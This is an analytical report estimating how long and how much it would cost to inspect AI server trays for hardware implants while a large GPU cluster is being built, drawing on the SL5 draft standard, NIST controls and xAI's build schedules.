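# The speed and cost of physically inspecting AI servers while a cluster is being built

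## What would be inspected, and who asks for it?

Physical inspection of AI servers means examining the hardware for signs of tampering, by eye, by camera or with X-rays, before it is used. It is a branch of supply-chain security, which deals with the risk that someone altered equipment at a factory, in a warehouse or on a truck before it reached the buyer. Companies that develop the most capable AI models buy servers in very large lots. They train and run their models on clusters, which are buildings full of linked servers whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. Foreign governments have strong reasons to steal or sabotage these models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting them, therefore calls on AI companies to inspect critical hardware before first use, with X-rays among the possible methods.

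Whether a company could do that without delaying construction depends on how many minutes each server takes, how many machines and trained people are available, and how much a delay would cost. There seems to be no published estimate for today's AI servers, so any total has to be calculated. The calculations here all use the same reference cluster of 1,400 racks with 72 GPUs each, or 100,800 GPUs, arriving at an even pace over 20 weeks.

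### Inside a 72-GPU rack

A rack-scale system is a cabinet of GPUs, processors and switches sold and run as one computer. NVIDIA's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera central processors and several kinds of networking chip. Most of this hardware sits in trays, flat metal units that slide out of the cabinet. Each cabinet has 18 compute trays, which hold the GPUs and processors, and nine switch trays, which connect them. That works out to four GPUs and two processors per compute tray.

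A compute tray holds several printed circuit boards under its lid. Each board is a stack of thin copper and fiberglass layers, with wiring running through the inside as well as across the surface. The big GPU and processor packages take up the middle, surrounded by memory, voltage regulators, and many capacitors and resistors, some of them barely visible without a magnifier. Cold plates, which are metal blocks with coolant running through them, press down on the hot chips. They cover the part of the board an inspector most wants to see and put dense metal in the path of an X-ray beam.

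The boards have to connect to each other and to the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes a cable-free modular tray that technicians can swap much faster than those in earlier 72-GPU racks. Boards inside such a tray plug into one another through dense connectors, so an inspector doesn't have to sort through cables. But a connector housing is a closed plastic box that carries power and data, which makes it a decent place to hide something.

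A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms) and contains roughly 1,300 chips and 1.3 million components, according to Hashrate Index, a data and news site for the Bitcoin-mining industry. Particle News' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance Per Watt* attributes the chip count and a weight of nearly two tons to Nvidia. It also gives the 1.3 million figure and says the parts come from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. The headline of Wccftech's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* rounds the component count to a million. Nvidia's product page confirms the GPU and processor counts, but the component total comes only from these secondary reports, and none of them says whether it includes parts such as screws. The 1.3 million figure is therefore safest to read as an order of magnitude.

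As a rough guide, if all of the cabinet's parts were spread evenly across its trays, each tray would hold about 48,000 components and 48 chips. The true averages are somewhat lower because some parts belong to the cabinet's own power equipment and wiring. The same arithmetic gives 1.8 billion components across the reference cluster, and an attacker could add just one part to one tray.

The tray is the natural unit of inspection. A two-ton cabinet does not fit into the X-ray machines that electronics factories use, and an image taken through the whole cabinet would show 27 trays overlapping. The reference cluster has 37,800 trays, of which 25,200 are compute trays.

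### Implants, altered firmware and altered chips

An implant is a component or circuit change secretly added to hardware to spy on it or sabotage it. It needs power and a position on a wire that carries something worth reading or changing. One such wire carries software from a memory chip to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators operate a server remotely. An implant on that wire can change a few bits while the controller starts up, so that the controller then runs the attacker's code, with wide powers over the server.

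The part can be as crude as an extra chip on the surface of the board. A more careful attacker might disguise it as a capacitor, hide it under a larger package, build it into a connector or bury it between the layers of the board. Better hiding places usually require access earlier in manufacturing, because an attacker can't insert a chip between the layers of a finished board. But attacks also happen in transit. Internal US National Security Agency documents, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2014, describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, fitting implants and sending the equipment on.

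Altered firmware leaves no such object behind. Firmware is the software that a device keeps in its own memory chips. An attacker who rewrites it changes only stored charges, so the chip looks the same in photographs and X-rays. Finding the change requires software that computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored code and compares it with one that the manufacturer has signed. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this kind of check among the ways to establish that a component is genuine. The same passage also mentions signs that a buyer can look for before accepting delivery, such as broken seals, wrong labels and inconsistent packaging.

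The hardest case is a chip whose circuit design or manufacturing process an attacker has altered, so that the backdoor is part of the silicon. The package has the right size, markings and contacts, and the altered transistors are nanometers across, far too small for a machine that images whole trays to detect. A laboratory can look for them by stripping the chip layer by layer, but that destroys it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor from the factory can bypass every other security mechanism, and they hold chip makers responsible for preventing it. Physical inspection is more likely to catch the cruder trick of replacing a genuine chip with a different one, because the substitute may differ in its outline, internal wiring or solder joints.

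So the realistic targets of physical inspection are implants and swapped parts, which are only some of the forms tampering can take. A company that inspected every tray perfectly would still need firmware checks and some reason to trust its chip suppliers.

The best-known and most disputed claim about implants in servers comes from *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had placed chips about the size of a grain of rice on motherboards for Supermicro, a Californian server maker, at subcontractors' factories in China. Its anonymous sources said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in unusually specific terms, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired examined a sample of boards and found no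 malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the subject in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, so the story is weak evidence that the attack took place. The technique is feasible, though. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall, using about $200 worth of equipment, and gained administrator access.

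### The demand for inspection

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, defined in 2024 for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The RAND researchers mapped 38 distinct ways of attacking an AI company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, a nonprofit, hosts the task force behind the standard, whose members come from AI companies, data-center operators, chip providers and government. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but caution that a mention is not an endorsement. The standard is a nonbinding draft. Its online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on June 4, 2026, and is still numbered 0.1.

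In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary with roughly 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. These people can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target, using infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. They might also compromise the supply chain. Such an adversary would presumably buy the same X-ray machines as the defender and test an implant against them before using it, so a procedure that reliably catches Elkins's soldered chip could miss the adversary's implant.

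In control SR-10 of the March 2026 text, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware components before first use and periodically afterwards. They name three techniques: radiographic examination (X-raying the inside of an object), material analysis (finding out what a part is made of) and electrical testing (measuring whether circuits behave as they should). They introduce the list with "such as", so a company could presumably satisfy the control with other methods, or with only one of these.

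SR-5(2), a neighboring control, is separate from SR-10. In it, Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to assess a sample of AI accelerators, the category of chip that includes GPUs, before accepting them. The assessment confirms that security functions work: that the accelerator can deny the host computer access to its memory, that it produces valid cryptographic proof of its state, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A GPU could pass all of these behavioral tests on a board with an implant a few centimeters away, so the word "sample" in SR-5(2) doesn't mean that companies may inspect only a sample under SR-10.

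In a facility that met the rest of the standard, an implant that copied model weights would struggle to get them out. The network would have no outside connections, hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and shielded cabinets would block radio emissions. These measures would protect poorly against sabotage, because an implant that corrupts calculations or shuts a server down on a set date doesn't need to send data out. Thiergart and colleagues count integrity and availability, which sabotage would damage, among the things to protect.

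Timing is a more awkward problem. The task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a company that decides after its servers are running can no longer inspect them before first use. If it fills a hall with racks in spring and chooses SL5 in autumn, it can only pull trays out of a running cluster and examine them after months of exposure. To keep the option open, it would have to start inspecting when the first racks arrive, possibly long before it knows whether it wants SL5.

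### What the texts leave open

Thiergart and colleagues' standard is an overlay on NIST's catalog. It reproduces NIST's controls and adds guidance. In NIST's version of SR-10, the organization decides which systems or components to inspect, and whether to inspect them at random, at a frequency it sets, or when something suggests a need, such as a change in packaging or factory location. NIST also gives the example of an employee returning from travel to a high-risk place, which suggests that the drafters had laptops in mind at least as much as halls full of GPUs.

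The SL5 draft supplies no values for SR-10, although it fills in many similar blanks elsewhere. For example, it sets the interval for rescreening staff at 13 to 18 months, depending on their access. For SR-10, it refers readers to a companion document, NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), where the phrase about inspecting before use and periodically thereafter originates. The companion's passage on SR-10 says to inspect critical systems and components "at a minimum", leaves each organization to determine which ones are critical, and adds that contracts should pass the requirement down to suppliers and subcontractors. The passage names no inspection technique, and the general catalog mentions X-rays only in its discussion of SR-5(2), in a long list of possible assessments.

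Neither NIST nor the SL5 draft sets a rate, price or deadline for inspections. NIST comes closest to acknowledging the cost under a different control, where it says that testing components for counterfeits and origin may require significant resources, and that organizations should prioritize these tests by criticality and threat.

The workload depends heavily on how a company fills in the blanks. If it drew one tray in a hundred at random, it would examine 378 trays in the reference cluster. If it declared only the accelerators critical, it would have to handle all 25,200 compute trays, because the GPUs are fixed to boards inside them. Adding the switch trays, which carry the GPUs' traffic, brings the total to 37,800, and "periodically" could mean repeating the inspections every year. A company could defend any of these choices under NIST's wording, but the small sample is hard to justify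 against the SL5 adversary. Random checks are good at catching an implant that runs through a whole production batch, but an opponent with $1 billion and years to spend could tamper with a handful of trays and accept the small risk that one of them is inspected. The threat model therefore points to inspecting every tray once, before first use, which for the reference cluster means 270 trays a day for 20 weeks.

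## How fast do servers arrive at a new AI cluster?

If the reference cluster arrives evenly over 20 weeks, 270 trays arrive each day. That is fast but not extreme, since the AI company xAI has brought similar hardware into service at up to roughly four times that pace. However long a single tray takes to inspect, inspection has to keep up with deliveries on average, or uninspected trays will pile up until deliveries end.

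### Dated schedules

In 2024 xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the 100,000 GPUs, reported that the build took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Each rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs each, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, so the cluster filled about 1,560 racks.

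Dividing those racks by 19 days gives 82 a day, which is almost certainly too high, since xAI could start training on part of the cluster while the rest was still arriving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, lists 25,000 GPUs in operation on August 11, 2024 and the full 100,000 on September 2. That increase works out to 53 racks a day for three weeks, which is probably still higher than the arrival rate, because some of the racks had probably been in the hall already, waiting for electricity or network connections.

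xAI then doubled Colossus to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the same milestone to February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. Perhaps the company counted GPUs in place and Epoch AI counted GPUs at work. Either way, published build times can differ by a factor of nearly two for the same machines.

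Colossus 2, xAI's newer and larger site in Memphis, uses Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips from Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock-market listing, contains the best schedule for any recent site. The first group of about 110,000 GB200 processors took 91 days to bring online, and the second, of 110,000 GB300s, took 64. The company expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated build log, lists the three groups as operating by October 19, 2025, April 6, 2026 and June 15, 2026.

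"Processors" has to mean single GPUs here. The first group draws about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. That is too little for Nvidia's GB200 module, which joins two GPUs to a central processor. Blackwell GPUs draw 1 to 1.4 kilowatts each, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, so the two GPUs alone would need at least 2 kilowatts. If the filing counted modules, the number of racks would double.

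The table converts these schedules into average rates, assuming 72 GPUs and 27 trays per rack at Colossus 2. For the third group, it uses the 70 days between Epoch AI's last two dates, because SpaceX gave no build time.

| Build | GPUs | Racks | Days | Racks a week | Time between trays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 2024 | 100,000 | 1,560 | 122 | 90 | 14 minutes (whole servers) |
| Colossus 2, first group | 110,000 | 1,530 | 91 | 118 | 3.2 minutes |
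| Colossus 2, second group | 110,000 | 1,530 | 64 | 167 | 2.2 minutes |
| Colossus 2, third group | 220,000 | 3,060 | about 70 | 306 | 1.2 minutes |
| Reference cluster | 100,800 | 1,400 | 140 | 70 | 5.3 minutes |

These are averages over the time it took to bring each group online, and deliveries may have followed a different pace. SpaceX does not explain when it started counting. If it started before the first rack arrived, deliveries were faster than the rates in the table, and if racks had already been collecting in a warehouse, deliveries were slower. The 91 days leave out much of the site work, because crews began clearing land at Colossus 2 almost eight months before the first group's date in the build log.

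All of these figures also come from one company that promotes itself as fast. SpaceX compares its times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. Other AI companies publish much less, and none seems to have published a figure comparable to Colossus's 19 days from first rack to first training run.

The evidence for Microsoft and OpenAI is indirect. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) points out that Microsoft had its first 72-GPU GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025. Those 14 months include training the model and preparing its release, so they are weak evidence of delivery speed. They suggest, though, that the first racks of a new design took a long time to become useful. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that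 the largest cloud companies have since brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. A week of inspection would lengthen that month by about a quarter, compared with about an eighth for the previous generation.

For buildings without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The reference cluster's 140 days are close to that, although they cover a different period, from the first delivery to the last. Twenty weeks therefore looks like a reasonable middle case, but a determined company can go much faster, as xAI did.

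The largest sites fill in stages over years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity*, updated in November 2026, puts completion of Fairwater Wisconsin, apparently the same site, in 2028. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, the GPUs in the first Colossus, when it became the largest site on Epoch AI's records in June 2025. Epoch AI now puts it at 818,000. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, so these figures don't convert directly into 72-GPU racks, but they show that deliveries continued well beyond 20 weeks.

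By the same measure, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s. Epoch AI equates the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 with 278,000 H100s, so Abilene would hold about 400,000 GPUs of that kind, as many as four reference clusters. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company that set up inspection for one cluster would probably still need it after the twentieth week, and would have to inspect more servers per week.

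### Output of the factories

In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that factories were producing approximately 1,000 GB300 racks a week, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. The company expected output to accelerate over the following quarter, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. No newer weekly figure seems to be public. Nvidia's data center revenue has since grown to $107.6 billion a quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. If revenue per rack had stayed constant, output would now be around 2,000 racks a week, but this is only a rough guess because revenue per rack has surely changed and the total includes other products.

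Most of those racks are probably still Blackwells. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, about a sixth of NVIDIA's revenue that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). But production is spreading quickly. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain, and someone could tamper with a part at any of them.

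At the 2025 rate, the industry could build the reference cluster's 1,400 racks in ten days. The buyer in the reference case takes 70 racks a week, or 7% of that output. The pace at a given site therefore depends on the buyer's share of output and the readiness of the building, rather than on the industry's total output. Inspecting everything the industry made in 2025 would have meant inspecting a tray every 22 seconds.

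### The path of one rack

A rack begins as a set of bare circuit boards. Machines place components on each board and solder them down, a stage manufacturers call L6, for level 6. According to NVIDIA's technical post on Vera Rubin, each of the two main boards in a compute tray has 17,000 components, and the whole rack has 1.3 million. With Vera Rubin, workers also attach the cold plates at L6, right after soldering, whereas in the Blackwell generation they did so later, according to Chu and colleagues. The main board's cold plate covers the entire board, so the components are hidden from then on.

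In the next step, tray assembly (L10), workers slot ten finished modules into a compute tray: two main boards, four network modules, a board across the middle that connects them all, and one module each for power, system management and the BlueField data processor. Nvidia lets customers change the last three, and Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the BlueField module with their own hardware or a cheaper network chip. Trays can therefore differ between buyers of the same rack.

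Nvidia's often-quoted five-minute figure applies to this stage. Nvidia says compute tray assembly has dropped from nearly two hours to five minutes, and Chu and colleagues attribute the same comparison to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, at the CES trade show in January 2026. Secondary accounts variously apply the figure to assembling a tray, swapping one, or assembling an entire rack. The confusion may have started because Nvidia described the change as up to 20 times faster "assembly and serviceability", which includes repairs, but gave no time for them.

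Part of the saving comes from moving work to an earlier stage. The five minutes don't include making the boards or fitting their cold plates, and presumably don't include testing the tray or sliding it into a rack. Even so, at five minutes each, one bench could assemble the reference cluster's daily 180 compute trays in 15 hours, while at two hours each they would need 15 benches working around the clock. The five-minute assembly time is close to the 5.3 minutes between arriving trays only by coincidence, and it is not an estimate of how long an inspector needs to take a tray apart.

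Workers then slide the trays into a cabinet, where the trays plug into a spine of about 5,000 copper cables at the back. The spine comes as four cartridges that the supplier has already assembled and tested. The factory runs the finished rack to check that its parts work together, then packs it for shipping. Nvidia and its assemblers don't seem to publish standard times for integration, factory testing or transport. Transport time varies most, from days by truck from a factory in Texas or Mexico to weeks by ship from Taiwan.

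At the data center, technicians roll the rack into position and connect it to electricity, coolant and the network. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack has two network ports for traffic to other racks, so each rack has 144 of these ports and the reference cluster has 201,600. Ten racks arrive a day, so technicians have to connect 1,440 ports a day to keep up, not counting cables between network switches.

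The last step is burn-in, in which technicians run the new hardware under heavy load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. Operators don't seem to share a standard duration. At Colossus, the first racks went from the loading dock to training in 19 days, so installation, cabling and any burn-in together took no longer than that. Cloud companies needed a month for Vera Rubin, so any burn-in there took at most a month.

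Ten racks arrive at the reference cluster each day, so if burn-in took three days, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30 racks would be in burn-in at any moment. Similarly, each extra day of inspection keeps another ten racks (270 trays) out of service and in need of floor space. With enough people and machines, longer inspections don't reduce the number of racks finished per day once the process is running.

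### Waiting for power and cooling

Hardware can also sit idle because the building is not ready. In early September 2025, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, but its gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi were not fully connected. Six weeks later they appeared to be connected, and Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 GPUs as online from then.

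The next step took longer. In January 2026 a new array of cooling fans was nearly finished, and Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing power hadn't changed since October. By April the array was running and the estimate had doubled. The site had no connection to the public grid, so it generated all its own power. In mid-May Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated that it had about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts.

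Satellite images can't show whether racks sat unused indoors during those months, and xAI may have timed its deliveries to match the cooling. But Epoch AI sees such delays often enough to have a rule for them. If a building still lacks power or cooling 150 days after its roof is finished, Epoch postpones its estimate of first operation until it sees evidence of both. In the reference cluster, each week of waiting would leave another 70 racks idle. Technicians could inspect the trays in those racks without delaying the cluster, although a builder who plans well will try to avoid such waits.

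### The reference cluster's pace

The reference cluster is close in size to each of xAI's first three groups. Its 1,400 racks arrive over 20 weeks, at a rate of 70 a week, or ten a day. Each rack holds 27 trays, so 1,890 trays arrive each week. That is 270 a day, made up of 180 compute trays and 90 switch trays. Inspectors working around the clock would receive a tray every 5.3 minutes on average.

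Few workplaces run around the clock. If a single shift worked 40 hours a week, it would have to finish a tray every 76 seconds to keep up with the same deliveries. The delivery period matters just as much:

| Delivery period | Racks a week | Trays a day | Interval, around the clock | Interval, 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 140 | 540 | 2.7 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 20 weeks | 70 | 270 | 5.3 minutes | 76 seconds |
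| 40 weeks | 35 | 135 | 10.7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

An inspection can take longer than the interval between trays, because several can go on at once. If each station inspects one tray at a time, the number of stations needed is the length of an inspection divided by that interval. If an inspection took an hour, the 20-week schedule would need 12 stations running around the clock (60 divided by 5.3, rounded up), or 48 on a 40-hour week. A ten-week schedule would need 23 stations around the clock, and a 40-week schedule would need six. The pace of xAI's second group at Colossus 2 would need 27.

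Real deliveries are less even than this. The 27 trays of a rack arrive together, and a truck brings several racks at once. If 140 racks arrived in one week instead of 70, stations with just enough capacity for the average would fall 1,890 trays behind and stay behind until deliveries slowed down. With 20% spare capacity, they could inspect 324 trays a day, 54 more than arrive on an average day, but would still need five weeks to clear the backlog.

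## How long does it take to open a GPU server and inspect it by eye or camera?

A technician would probably need between 15 and 95 minutes to take a tray out of its rack, photograph everything visible under the lid and return it to service. Also removing the cold plates to see the parts beneath them would raise the total to between 75 minutes and five and a half hours. Both ranges are sums of estimates for each step, because server makers publish detailed repair procedures but rarely say how long they take.

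### Seals, labels and serial numbers

The inspector first checks the packaging and the rack for broken seals. They then read the serial number on each tray and compare it with the manufacturer's shipping list. With a barcode scanner, this might take two minutes a tray, or five if the inspector also looks closely for labels that someone has lifted and stuck back on.

Factories keep more detailed records that a buyer could ask for. *Common Machine Vision Inspections in AI Server and Data Center Component Manufacturing*, a marketing page from the factory-camera maker Keyence, describes how manufacturers read the codes on individual boards and match them to each unit's build record. With those records, an inspector could check the boards inside a tray as well as the tray itself.

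A recent criminal case shows that a server's label proves little. The case is about smuggling servers to China, and prosecutors do not allege that anyone added implants. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to break US export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, purportedly for its own use, and many of them went on to China. To hide this, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers.

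The manufacturer audited the warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies reappeared for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, so the audit apparently hadn't exposed them. Prosecutors say that before the second visit, the defendant Ting-Wei Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging while surveillance cameras filmed them. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* also reports an allegation that an auditor from the manufacturer missed a separate inspection because he was enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

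Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

Anyone who had tried to switch on one of the dummies would have known at once that it was fake. A server with an implant is harder to catch because it works normally and has its own genuine labels. An attacker who opens it in transit has to reseal the packaging convincingly, but doesn't need to move any stickers. Checking labels takes two minutes and is still worthwhile because it can reveal a swapped tray, but it doesn't replace looking inside.

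### Under the lid

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* covers a 72-GPU Blackwell rack and says only trained technicians should do the job. The technician slides the tray out, presses two latches to free it from its rails and moves it onto a mechanical lift. They then cover the tray's four data connectors and two coolant fittings. Lenovo warns against leaving several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over.

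The trays in a rack therefore have to come out one after another. If it takes 3 to 10 minutes to pull a tray out and as long to put it back, handling alone takes 2.7 to 9 hours for a rack of 27 trays. Teams can work on several racks in parallel, and would have to with ten racks arriving a day.

Draining the coolant can add another step. When Lenovo's technicians remove a tray that has been in use, they drain it by blowing compressed air through it for about five minutes. They then fill it with nitrogen at 25 pounds per square inch and write the reading on a tag. Replacement trays also arrive filled with nitrogen. If new racks do too, a buyer could skip the draining by inspecting them before anyone connects the coolant.

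Once the lid is off, the inspector photographs the inside of the server. The smallest server-board parts that Keyence mentions are size 0201, about 0.6 by 0.3 millimeters. If the image needs ten pixels across the narrow side of such a part, each pixel can cover at most 0.03 millimeters. Assuming the tray interior measures 45 by 75 centimeters, the inspector would need 375 million pixels, or 15 photographs from a 25-megapixel camera, plus some for overlap. A motorized camera could probably take these in two minutes, and a person with a handheld camera in ten.

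Software then compares the photographs with a golden reference, which is a trusted unit, design file or set of images showing how the tray should look. The comparison takes a few minutes at most. These totals exclude the time a person needs to resolve any alarms.

On a Vera Rubin tray, the photographs would not show anything under the main boards' cold plates. At 17,000 components a board, that is 612,000 per rack, almost half of the reported total. The smaller modules may be partly covered too, because NVIDIA has removed the fans and the modules' chips need some other cooling. The photographs also would not show the undersides of the boards, which face the tray floor. Inspecting a tray with the lid off is mainly useful for finding crude additions, such as a loose wire, an extra circuit board or a chip soldered onto an exposed part of a module.

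Before the tray goes back, someone has to check that it doesn't leak. In Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, the technician can compare the nitrogen pressure with the reading on the tag to detect a large leak. The technician then pumps in coolant until no more air bubbles come out, and opens and closes a valve three to five times to release trapped air. Finding smaller leaks requires better equipment. Cincinnati Test Systems' *Leak Testing Cooling Components and Assemblies for Data Centers* describes sealing a part under pressure and checking whether the pressure falls, or filling it with a gas such as helium and measuring how much escapes.

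The last step is to test the electronics. In the service manual for its GB200 racks, NVIDIA (2025) recommends a stress test after servicing and before a system enters production. The full version takes about 20 minutes. The low case excludes it because it adds no time if the operator already planned to run burn-in after the inspection.

| Step in a lid-off look | Low (minutes) | High (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
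| Check seals, labels and serial numbers | 2 | 5 |
| Pull the tray out of the rack | 3 | 10 |
| Drain coolant and fill with nitrogen | 0 | 10 |
| Take off the lid | 1 | 5 |
| Photograph the visible parts | 2 | 10 |
| Compare with the golden reference | 1 | 5 |
| Put the lid back on | 1 | 5 |
| Leak-test and refill | 2 | 15 |
| Return the tray to the rack | 3 | 10 |
| Stress test | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **15** | **95** |

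Only the draining and stress-test times come from published figures. The other times are estimates based on the written procedures, and a trial on ten trays would improve them. If switch trays take as long as compute trays, and each tray occupies a station for the whole time, the reference cluster would need 3 to 18 stations running around the clock, or 12 to 75 running 40 hours a week.

### Removing the cold plates

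A full teardown exposes the hidden components but requires taking apart the cooling system. Lenovo's *Remove the water loop* shows roughly what this involves, although it covers a different GB200 server with hoses and cables inside. The technician first removes the lid, a cross bar, the rear wall, the drive cages and the network adapters, and unplugs the cables from the GPU boards. They then undo at least 67 screws that hold the cooling loop in place, and use another 36 to attach a carrying bracket and handles so that the loop doesn't bend. After lifting the loop out, they wipe the old thermal material off the chips and plates with alcohol.

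Thermal material fills the gaps between a chip and its cold plate to carry heat across. In Lenovo's *Install the water loop*, the technician spreads new grease, positions new pads with a stencil and tightens the cold-plate screws in a prescribed order, first lightly and then fully. Removal and refitting involve about 220 screw operations. At five to ten seconds each, the screws alone would take 18 to 37 minutes.

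Replacing the pads also takes time. For servers with B200 GPUs, Lenovo's *Install the rear B200 GPU cold plate module* tells the technician to press a pad onto each of four cold plates and wait one to two minutes for it to stick. Each GPU also gets ten small putty pads. None of these pads can be reused after a teardown, and they all expire. If Rubin GPUs need as many, tearing down every compute tray in the reference cluster would use 100,800 of the larger pads and about a million putty pads.

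Factory assembly times offer a second way to estimate the work. A tray for the Blackwell-generation GB300 rack took about 100 minutes to assemble, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Bell, an Nvidia executive quoted in Fast Company Middle East, puts the older trays at two to three hours. Much of this work was done by hand. Instrumental, which sells software to electronics manufacturers, describes trays with hundreds of connectors that workers have to plug together.

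Vera Rubin's five-minute assembly should make a teardown quicker, but perhaps not by much, because the five minutes don't include fitting the cold plates. An inspector who wants to see the main boards has to undo that step, and no one seems to have published how long it takes.

| Extra step in a full teardown | Low (minutes) | High (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove modules and cold plates | 15 | 60 |
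| Clean off old thermal material | 5 | 20 |
| Photograph both sides of the boards | 5 | 10 |
| Apply new thermal material | 10 | 30 |
| Refit cold plates and modules | 20 | 90 |
| Additional leak testing | 5 | 30 |
| **Total, including the lid-off look** | **75** | **335** |

The low case is for a tray with Vera Rubin's cable-free design, opened by an experienced crew with the right jigs. The high case is for a tray closer to Blackwell's. To inspect the 180 compute trays that arrive each day, a company would need 10 to 42 stations running around the clock, or 40 to 176 running 40 hours a week. Some stations may need more than one person, because Lenovo's *Remove the rear B200 GPU cold plate module* requires two people and a lifting device to remove the cold plates from its B200 server.

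The damage from opening a server may matter more than the time it takes. GB200 systems had persistent coolant leaks, mainly at the quick-connect fittings, even though the fittings had gone through factory stress tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*. Even just taking the lid off to look inside disturbs two of these fittings on every compute tray. A cold plate reinstalled at a slight tilt cools the chip badly. Keyence warns that a bent connector pin can pass the first test and cause failures later, as the hardware repeatedly heats and cools, so a 20-minute stress test won't catch every mistake.

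Nobody seems to have published a damage rate for opening these trays. Bell says workers have a 95% chance of assembling a Vera Rubin tray correctly the first time. If inspectors did no better when reassembling them, 1,260 of the reference cluster's 25,200 compute trays would need a second attempt. Most of those errors would presumably show up in testing and cause delays rather than damage, but some would break parts that had worked on arrival.

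Warranty is another obstacle. NVIDIA lists only three parts of its GB200 rack that customers can replace: power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* for the GB300 rack say that only Lenovo-certified technicians should do service work, and that anyone else who does it has to accept responsibility. A buyer who removed cold plates without the seller's agreement could have trouble making a warranty claim for a GPU that failed a month later. A buyer ordering 100,800 GPUs can probably negotiate an exception or have the seller's own technicians do the work, but those technicians would then have the access to the inside of every tray that an attacker wants.

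### Automated optical inspection

Factories already photograph circuit boards with automated optical inspection (AOI). A conveyor carries the board under one or more cameras while lamps light it from several angles. Software checks whether each part in the design file is present, the right way round and properly soldered. Commercial machines typically cover tens of square centimeters a second. At 30 square centimeters a second, each side of a 1,500-square-centimeter board would take 50 seconds.

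AOI machines are built for bare boards, so using one at the data center would require fully disassembling the server first. In the factory, the machine can photograph the whole main board in the short period between soldering and the fitting of the cold plate. The pictures can show tampering that happened before they were taken, but not later changes to the board.

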